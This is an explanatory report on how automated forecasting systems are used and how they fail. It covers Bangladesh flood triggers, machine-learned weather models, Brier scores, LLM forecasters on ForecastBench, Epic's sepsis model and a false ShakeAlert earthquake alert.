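# Automated forecasting in high-stakes decisions: how failures are handled and what institutions need before they rely on it

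## What are automated forecasting systems, and who relies on them?

An automated forecasting system is software, together with its data feeds and delivery channels, that issues predictions without a person making each one. Weather services have run these systems for decades, and emergency agencies, banks, hospitals and governments now run them too. The output is usually a probability, such as a 60% chance that a river will pass its danger level or a 4% chance that a borrower will default. A person or another program then acts on it by closing a road, refusing a loan or sending money. Every system is wrong some of the time, so an institution that relies on one has to decide beforehand how it will handle errors and who will be responsible for the results.

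### One flood forecast, from data to cash

In July 2024, a forecast of flooding on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh triggered warnings to two million people and cash payments to nearly 90,000 households before the flood arrived. That case includes most of the parts of any automated forecast.

A monsoon flood forecast begins with a weather forecast, which begins with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, combines a previous short-range forecast with around 60 million quality-controlled observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). The result is an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, and every six hours that estimate becomes the starting point for new forecasts. Errors can enter even at this stage. Instruments fail, and ECMWF's *Forecaster User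 Guide* cautions that the centre rejects observations that contradict its background estimate, which can discard good data, for instance from buoys near a hurricane.

A weather model then carries the estimate forward in time, and a river model converts rain into flow. Either model can be wrong about the amount or the place. Because small errors in the starting state grow, forecasters run the weather model many times from slightly different starting points (an ensemble) and estimate the probability of an event from the share of runs in which it happens. If the runs are too similar, the probability is overconfident.

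The next step is to set a threshold. The Bangladesh scheme takes forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and from the country's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, the rule in the scheme's first year was to start getting ready when a forecast showed, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that flow at the Bahadurabad gauging station would cross 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. The river reaches that level about one year in five. The scheme would miss floods if the threshold were too high and spend its money on ordinary high water if it were too low.

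On 4 July 2024 the forecasts crossed the thresholds then in force. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes, according to South Asia Times' *Early Warning*. ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024* describes what happened next. Volunteers, radio, television and local disaster committees spread the warning, and the households selected for help received it the same day. Twelve hours after the activation, the World Food Programme (WFP) sent these 89,560 households $43 each through a mobile payment service. It had identified them from the government's social protection databases. Any of these channels can fail even when the forecast is perfect. An outdated database or a payment service outage would have left families without the money.

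Triggers can also activate too late. In April 2026, a different Bangladeshi trigger, for flash floods, reached its threshold at Moulavibazar only after the observed water level had passed the danger mark and the crop fields were under water, WFP reported.

### The kinds in use

Weather models are either physics-based or machine-learned, and ECMWF runs both. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the laws of physics on a global grid with points 9 km apart. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is machine-learned and uses a coarser 28 km grid. ECMWF made the AIFS operational alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025. It claimed that the AIFS outperformed the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS to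 Cycle 50r1 and the AIFS to version 2, which added the centre's first machine-learned forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe first training the model on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. It learned to predict conditions six hours ahead from the atmosphere's present state and its state six hours earlier. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input, and a ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Nothing in such a model guarantees physically possible forecasts. A version from before the launch often produced negative rainfall, so the developers added a final layer that keeps outputs within possible limits. The first operational release still had a fault in its precipitation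 forecasts, which ECMWF corrected on 27 August 2025. The AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model also start from the same initial conditions, so bad input data can affect both.

Warning systems add a rule to a forecast, so that an alert goes out or a fund pays when the forecast passes a certain level. The Bangladesh flood scheme, for example, now runs under the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, with triggers and funding agreed in advance. The UN now relies on such forecasts well beyond one river. In July 2026, its relief chief put up to $100 million on standby ahead of a forecast El Niño, with more than $20 million already allocated in six countries (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action*).

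Risk scores apply the same idea to individuals. Predict, an online tool for patients and doctors after breast cancer surgery, estimates survival up to 15 years ahead under different treatments. It is based on a regression analysis of 3,700 women, and about 30,000 people used it each month, according to the statistician David Spiegelhalter in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018). Hospitals have also used scores to decide which patients get more attention. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes a 2019 study in *Science* of software from the health company Optum, which was then used to manage the care of more than 200 million US patients. The study found that the software gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients because it used past cost as a stand-in for need.

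Banks use credit scores to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders often keep the formula secret to protect their competitive edge, though IMA's *The Debate about Algorithms* points out that they must be able to explain it to regulators and justify decisions if asked. Central banks use models to forecast growth and inflation, and the forecasts normally go to a committee.

The newest kind is the LLM forecaster, which is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. In the simplest versions, such as LLMTime, the model receives a series of numbers written as text and continues it. More elaborate versions take a question with a fixed resolution date, search for news, use calculators or specialist models, revise, and give a probability. They can use evidence that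 never appears in a table of past values, such as a policy announcement, and some have approached the accuracy of human forecasters on selected question sets. They also have a new weakness, which is that the written reasoning can read well even when the final number does not follow from it, and nobody can check the forecast against the outcome when it is issued.

### Calibration and the Brier score

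Probability forecasts have to be tested over many events, because a single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will occur.

The Brier score measures the quality of probabilities by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), then averaging over all cases. Lower scores are better. If a system gives three rivers flood chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and the first two flood, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, and the score is their mean, about 0.047. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

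Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest probability. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the event's randomness, which no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. Spiegelhalter compared methods for predicting who survived the *Titanic*, testing them on passengers held back from training and scoring their probabilities (lower is better). Giving everybody the overall survival rate of 39% is close to calibrated but does not distinguish between passengers, and it scored 0.232. A simple decision tree scored 0.139. A second tree, fitted too closely to the training data, predicted the right outcome equally often (80.6% of the time) but scored 0.150 because its probabilities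 were less accurate. An institution that counted only correct predictions would rate the two trees equally, but the difference would matter once it had to decide how high a probability must be before it acts.

### When a forecast justifies action

Suppose a city can put up temporary flood barriers at a cost C of 3 million, and that the barriers would prevent a loss L of 10 million if a flood came. If the probability of a flood is q, going without barriers costs an average of qL in preventable damage. Putting them up costs C whether or not it floods, so it is cheaper on average when q exceeds C/L. This ratio is the action threshold, which here is 30%. The barriers are worth putting up at a 40% chance of flood, when they prevent an expected 4 million of damage, but not at 20%, when they prevent an expected 2 million.

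Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out this derivation for weather forecasts and collects some estimates of the ratio for real activities: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. When the ratio is this low, even correct decisions produce many false alarms. A council that grits whenever the chance of ice is at least 12.5% will find no ice on about seven in eight of the nights that just meet that threshold. Gritting on those nights is still the right decision, so a run of false alarms is poor evidence that a system is broken.

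The probability at which it makes sense to act also depends on the user. Richardson found that yes/no forecasts of rain five days ahead gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts were useful to a much wider range of users, because each could choose a different probability at which to act.

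All this assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated. If floods follow only 20% of its "35%" forecasts, the city in the example will put up its barriers after every such forecast and lose a million on average each time. Forecasters can adjust the probabilities to correct a steady bias, but they need a track record to do so.

The formula also assumes that the consequences can be measured in money and that the user cares only about the long-run average. A family that one flood would ruin has good reason to act at a probability below C/L. A fund with a fixed budget may have to wait for a probability above C/L, since it can afford only so many false alarms. C also leaves out the cost of staying ready to act. In Turkana, Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months registering 1,300 households and watching for a drought or flood signal. The threshold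 was never met and no cash went out, but the programme still cost about $112,000, according to *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026).

### Advice and automatic triggers

The same probability can be given to a person as advice or trigger an action automatically. ECMWF wants its forecasts treated as advice. It tells forecasters to question results from many sources and judge the uncertainty for themselves rather than simply follow model output.

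In an anticipatory fund, by contrast, people decide once, in advance, to release money whenever a forecast meets a set rule. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* describes a case from 2020. The heads of the UN agencies endorsed the plan on 25 June, and the UN's relief coordinator approved it a day later. On 4 July the forecast reached the readiness trigger, which released the money automatically.

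Forecast triggers can fail in cases that don't fit their thresholds. In one framework for cyclones, OCHA lets partners start all activities without further approval once the action trigger is reached. A second trigger, based on observation, lets agencies spend all of the funds if a cyclone stays below the forecast thresholds but still does severe harm.

Many arrangements fall between forecasts that only advise staff and forecasts that trigger action automatically. For the 2026 flash flood, a working group confirmed that the threshold had been crossed before any action was taken. How much this kind of check adds depends on whether the people doing it ever say no. If staff always accept a system's advice, it works as an automatic trigger, even if it is officially called advice.

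### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how people feel or behave towards a system, while trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be to place and refuse trust well, rather than simply to increase it. The savers who gave their money to Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. Placing and refusing trust well means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

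Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, applies the distinction to software, separating claims made *by* an algorithm from claims made *about* it. "There is a 60% chance of flooding" is a claim by the system, and calibration is the natural check on it. "Our model beats the physics-based ones by up to 20%" is a claim about the system, usually made by its developers, and needs different evidence. Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of evaluation modelled on drug testing: performance on test cases, comparison with human judgement in the laboratory, controlled trials in the field, and monitoring in routine use.

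The later phases can show that a system is beneficial even when its outputs are often wrong. His 2018 talk describes a trial in which 40 junior emergency doctors, some of them using a diagnostic program, saw more than 5,000 patients with acute abdominal pain over 29 months. The program was 64% accurate, and when it indicated appendicitis it was right less than half the time. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. He attributes this to the forms and the computer, which he says encouraged the doctors to commit to a diagnosis of their own.

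Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in algorithms at all. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* attributes to Hatherley the view that an algorithm can be reliable, as a bridge is, but never trustworthy, as a colleague can be, because it cannot break a commitment. The same essay offers a reply from Ferrario and colleagues, who define trusting an algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the monitoring and control of whatever makes it reliable. That definition suits institutions fairly well, since anyone can observe how much checking has stopped. The objection still has some force, because software cannot answer for a missed flood. Institutional trust, meaning an organisation's settled willingness to let a system's output shape decisions for which the organisation will answer, therefore has to extend to the people who run the system.

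Forecasts also need to be trusted to be useful. ECMWF tells its users that "a good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast," and the families along the Jamuna had to believe the warning early enough to move their cattle.

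## Why is a good accuracy record not enough?

An institution choosing a forecasting system will usually look first at its accuracy record, and some LLM forecasters now have very good ones. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The claim holds up fairly well, but it rests on average performance across questions that FRI chose. An institution needs to know how a system will perform on its own questions, especially the few where a bad forecast would do serious harm.

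### The parity claim

ForecastBench is FRI's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Its questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. FRI considers the market questions the better test of human-like judgement, because many of them concern one-off events for which no data series gives the answer.

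The top system in July came from Cassi, a British startup. It splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another LLM then weighs the models' reasoning and produces the final probability. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On FRI's preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

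FRI tested the null hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the tested direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a test with too few questions can also fail to detect a real gap. FRI wrote that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI outperformance, that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve.

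The comparison has less data on human forecasters than on AI systems. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answer different questions, posed later. FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty to make them comparable, but concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

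The loudest objections came from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise. It also says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems accordingly. Some superforecasters raised the problem of repeated attempts. One, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noted that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

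These complaints are reasonable, but newer evidence has weakened the one about the old human baseline. Metaculus runs a contest in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best people may still be better than the best single system. But the overall result looks much like FRI's, and it doesn't depend on a two-year-old baseline.

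On 5 September 2026, an AI system also won an open tournament, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A tournament win is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, likens such wins to exhibition results.

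FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Harford (2026) wrote in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this was still under way in October. He gave the current scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI system, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Until the new results are published, ForecastBench's comparison depends on the forecasts from 2024.

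### Did the system make the forecast or copy it?

ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. Prediction market prices are decent forecasts, so a system can build a respectable record by repeating them. FRI found that GPT-4.5 did roughly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

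A forecast copied from a market may be accurate, but the buyer could have had it for free. Its accuracy is also poor evidence of how well the system will forecast questions that have no market, such as whether one supplier will default or one river will flood. Much institutional forecasting is about questions like these.

In August 2026, Dominus tested whether each of the 527 ForecastBench forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions did better or worse than the market. ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's, so a forecaster that only matches the market averages zero. After a correction for running so many tests at once, 442 of the 527 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

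The correction matters because, among hundreds of entries, a few will look good by luck. By Dominus's count, 90 entries might have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and chance alone would make about two of those appear to beat the market. Exactly two entries did, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Both had attracted attention before the analysis, which is a reason to take their uncorrected results more seriously than those of two entries picked out afterwards. The test was also a bit harsh because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a price ten days older. On the published index, someone who copied the older price would score 70.93. Cassi scored 5.67 points more than that and the superforecasters 4.67 more, but three-quarters of the leaderboard scored 70.93 or less.

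FRI's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of a system like Cassi, scored 51.5 without the market price, barely better than answering 50% to every question. They scored 68.1 when given the price, but would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a self-published preprint, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and finds that the 2024 superforecasters did add information. These results don't prove that any particular entrant copies the price, because a system that reasons well will often agree with a good market, and outside teams don't publish their prompts.

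Relying on the market is most harmful when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market, and its written rationale for the April 2026 meeting cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. A central bank might be happy with a cheap forecast about as accurate as the market's, but such a system would not give it a second opinion on the market.

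Published scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had not changed. The score fell because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had become harder. A vendor whose August score is lower than a rival's April score may therefore be no less accurate.

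### What an average hides

Even an honestly reported record on a fixed set of questions averages easy cases with hard ones, and minor errors with serious ones. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), six language models answered 3,000 Polymarket questions without search tools or market prices. On the later questions, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.183 to 0.192. Their real advantage was about 0.03, because giving every question the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Comparing them with the 0.25 for answering 50% every time makes the advantage look larger.

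The averages also hid large differences between subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.009 worse overall than the older Opus 4.1, but it was 0.127 worse on geopolitics (0.229 against 0.102). There were only 34 geopolitics questions, so some of that gap may be due to chance, and newer models have since replaced both. But a foreign ministry that accepted the upgrade because the overall scores were nearly the same could have received much worse forecasts on geopolitics, the subject it cared about.

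The same thing can happen with rare events inside a single subject. Suppose two flood forecasters, A and B, cover the same 1,000 days, and disasters occur on 10 of them. The city from the previous section, whose barriers cost 3 million and prevent 10 million of damage, has an action threshold of 30%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on each of 990 quiet days | 5% | 0% |
| Forecast on each of 10 disaster days | 50% | 29% |
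| Brier score | 0.00498 | 0.00504 |
| Disaster days on which the city acts | 10 | 0 |
| Total cost to the city | 30 million | 100 million |

The squared errors add up to 990 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.5² = 4.975 for A and 10 × 0.71² = 5.041 for B. Divided by 1,000, both give a Brier score of about 0.0050, roughly half the 0.0099 that a constant forecast of 1% would get. Yet with B the city loses exactly what it would have lost with no forecast at all. Comparing the average forecast with the 1% disaster rate would even make B look better than A, since B's average is 0.29% and A's is 5.45%.

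The scores are close because the Brier score counts users with every possible action threshold equally. If the event causes an avoidable loss of 1 and protection costs *c*, a user should act when the forecast probability exceeds *c*, so *c* is the user's threshold. When a system forecasts *p* and nothing happens, everyone with a threshold below *p* has paid for protection they didn't need, and these costs add up to *p*²/2. When the event does happen, everyone with a threshold above *p* went unprotected and lost an avoidable 1 − *c*, which adds up to (1 − *p*)²/2. Both totals are half the squared error that the Brier score averages.

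System A's errors on quiet days hurt people with thresholds below 5%, because they end up acting every day. System B's extra errors on disaster days hurt people with thresholds between 29% and 50%. These harms nearly cancel when averaged across thresholds, but each user has only one threshold, so a raisin grower with a threshold of 3% should choose B, while the city should choose A.

With B's full record, the city could see that every forecast of 29% preceded a disaster and lower its trigger to match. But it would need to have seen several disasters to learn this. After only one or two, it could not tell whether a 29% forecast meant disaster was certain or whether the disasters had followed by chance. A better record on quiet days also gives people less reason to look for the problem.

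According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions and contracts found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

### Record-breaking weather

Machine-learned weather models have a weakness a little like system B's. They are very accurate on ordinary days but tend to understate extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES, the high-resolution version of ECMWF's physics-based forecast, with three machine-learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. It also tested the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational use.

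To find the records, the researchers divided all land except Antarctica into grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2017, the period on which the models had mostly trained. They counted any value in 2020 beyond those limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, but they come from many climates and seasons. Records from 2018 gave the same pattern.

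Over the whole of 2020, all three AI models beat HRES on wind speed at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less, when a warning service has to decide whether to act, and narrowed beyond five days.

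The AI models mostly underestimated how extreme record-breaking weather would be. Their temperature forecasts were too low during heat records and too high during cold records, and their wind forecasts were too low during wind records. They also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme weather in their training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its errors on cold records stayed nearly constant regardless of the margin.

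Zhang and colleagues think this is because the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas a physics-based model can calculate a temperature that nobody has observed. Training probably adds to the problem, because a model that learns to minimise squared error does best by predicting the mean of the possible outcomes, which smooths out sharp peaks. Still, AI models don't have to fail on every new extreme. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because its training data included similar storms elsewhere.

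A model that predicted records every day would score very well on a test that used only days when a record fell. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, using only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one happened. HRES still did better. They also measured how many forecast records came true and how many actual records the models had predicted, and HRES did better on the two measures taken together.

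The study's more serious limitation is the age of the models it tested. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, an outside researcher, called them an "older generation". Each produces a single forecast, while newer probabilistic models produce a range of possible outcomes, and their developers claim they capture extremes better. The study tested none of these newer models, nor ECMWF's own AIFS, and it left out rainfall. Zhang and colleagues expect the newer models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data. That is plausible but still a prediction, and running the same test on the newer models could settle it. In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel, which ECMWF already does.

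### When the record comes from somewhere else

An institution often has to judge a system by its results on other people's questions, and for LLM forecasters those may be a different kind of question from the institution's own. Tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen. Officials more often ask conditional questions, about what will happen *if* they do something, such as raise interest rates or close a border. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which drew on conversations with FRI researchers in 2026, reports that about a year earlier FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Cassi, however, is confident in its own system's conditional forecasts and already provides them to paying institutions, according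 to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. FRI was working on a benchmark that should give a better idea of who is right.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the official's question. A recession may be more likely if a government loses an election, but perhaps only because a weak economy makes governments lose. To choose a policy, the official needs to know what the policy itself would change, and nobody can rerun history to check. FRI's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Long-range forecasts are hard to check simply because their outcomes take decades to arrive.

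For risk scores, the change is more often in where the model is used. The best-known example is a model that estimated hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic told its customers that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

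Wong and colleagues independently tested the model on 38,455 stays at their University of Michigan hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. At the alert threshold they examined, the model would have flagged 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

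Epic objected that the researchers had not done the local tuning that should come before use. Part of the gap also came from how each side defined the onset of sepsis. Epic's developers defined it partly by when clinicians intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model's inputs included doctors' antibiotic orders, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected an infection.

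A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2024, showed how much the timing of predictions matters. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The same model at the same hospital could therefore look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which predictions the researchers counted, and only the early ones could have given a doctor new information.

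Results also differed between hospitals. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network. The model could still help in the right setting. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. For one group of patients, staff saw the model's warnings and pharmacists received them too. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. The trial tested the warnings and the pharmacists' involvement together, so it can't show how much the model contributed by itself.

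Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis onset, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training deals with some of the differences between hospitals, but it also means that each hospital runs a slightly different model and has to measure its accuracy for itself.

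## How do forecasting systems fail?

Epic's sepsis model produced scores at every hospital that used it, even where the scores were little better than guessing. No error message appeared because the software was running normally. Failures like this can last for years, so it matters whether anyone notices a failure as well as where it begins.

A failure can begin in the inputs, the model, the delivery channels, or the way people use the forecast. It can also begin in upstream software, which another organisation runs and whose output the system takes in. The examples in this table come from an imaginary flood warning service like the one on the Jamuna.

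| Where the failure begins | An obvious failure | A failure that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A river gauge stops reporting | A jammed gauge keeps reporting the same level |
| Upstream software | The weather forecast doesn't arrive | The weather service changes its model, and its rainfall forecasts shift slightly |
| Model | The model forecasts negative rainfall | The model underestimates any flood larger than those in its training data |
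| Delivery | The mobile payment service goes down | Warnings go to phone numbers that people no longer use |
| Use | An official openly overrules the forecast | Staff lower the probability before the official sees it |

The right-hand column lists silent failures, in which everything seems to work while forecasts or warnings go wrong. They often do more harm than obvious failures because they last longer. Staff who see that a gauge is dead can switch to another the same day, but a jammed gauge may supply wrong levels for a whole season. In dry weather nobody has reason to suspect it, because "no flood expected" is the right forecast anyway.

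### Bad luck or a bad forecast?

Some apparent failures are only bad luck. If a service gives a town a 10% chance of flooding and the town floods, the forecast may have been sound or badly wrong, and a single flood is little evidence either way.

Suppose an official is 95% sure that the service is sound, meaning that floods follow 10% of its "10%" forecasts. She gives a 5% chance to a fault that makes floods follow 40% of them. A flood after one of these forecasts is four times as likely if there is a fault, so it raises the odds of a fault from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. She should look into it, but the service is still probably sound. If eight floods followed 20 independent "10%" forecasts, the same calculation would put the probability of a fault at 96%.

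Few institutions have 20 comparable disasters to check a system's forecasts against. A single event can still be strong evidence of a fault if the system had given it a probability near zero. Inspecting the system can also provide strong evidence. A log showing that a gauge jammed proves there was a fault, even if the forecast came true.

People often judge forecasters by the outcome. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed about 300 people, a court convicted a group of seismologists of manslaughter, though an appeals court overturned most of the convictions. In *Responsible forecasting*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024) treat this as a case of moral luck, in which blame depends on things outside a person's control. They also ask how to judge a careless forecasting procedure that exposes people to risk but happens to harm nobody. An institution that investigates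 only after disasters will miss those procedures.

### The false earthquake warning of December 2025

Forecasts from ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the American West Coast, are easier to check. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the system with universities and other partners. ShakeAlert detects an earthquake that has already begun and predicts the shaking in places the waves have yet to reach. If it reports an earthquake that never happened, that single report is enough to show that it failed.

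On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. People nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, according to Fang (2025) in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*.

*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system turns ground movement into a warning. Some programs process the sensor signals, and others then estimate the earthquake's location and size. One of these, EPIC, uses the first few seconds of the P-waves, which travel faster than the waves that do most of the damage. The system combines the estimates and calculates how strong the shaking will be. If the magnitude and shaking are high enough, a decision module issues a message, which outside operators pass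 on to phones or use to trigger automatic actions such as slowing a train.

People need an estimated 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so nobody has time to check an earthquake alert before it goes out. ShakeAlert relies instead on agreement between sensors. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, must supply data before the system can issue an alert.

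On 4 December, five stations seemed to agree. The official findings, in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), identify a fault or a false signal at each one:

- Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres were malfunctioning.
- A fourth station had a malfunctioning seismometer.
- The fifth station, in an urban area, picked up local noise. This is common in such places, but the noise is rarely strong enough to cause concern.

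The four-sensor rule protects against false alarms only if stations fail independently. Here a single communications problem accounted for three of the five readings. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The five readings therefore had only three separate causes, fewer than the four the rule was meant to guarantee. The software also had safeguards against such false signals, but USGS concluded that they had "proved insufficient".

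The communications problem may have started with a faulty power system at one Nevada station. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports a preliminary finding by Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, that the power system had played a role. Angie Lux, a project scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said that the station had created data transmission problems and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. The later USGS findings don't mention the power system.

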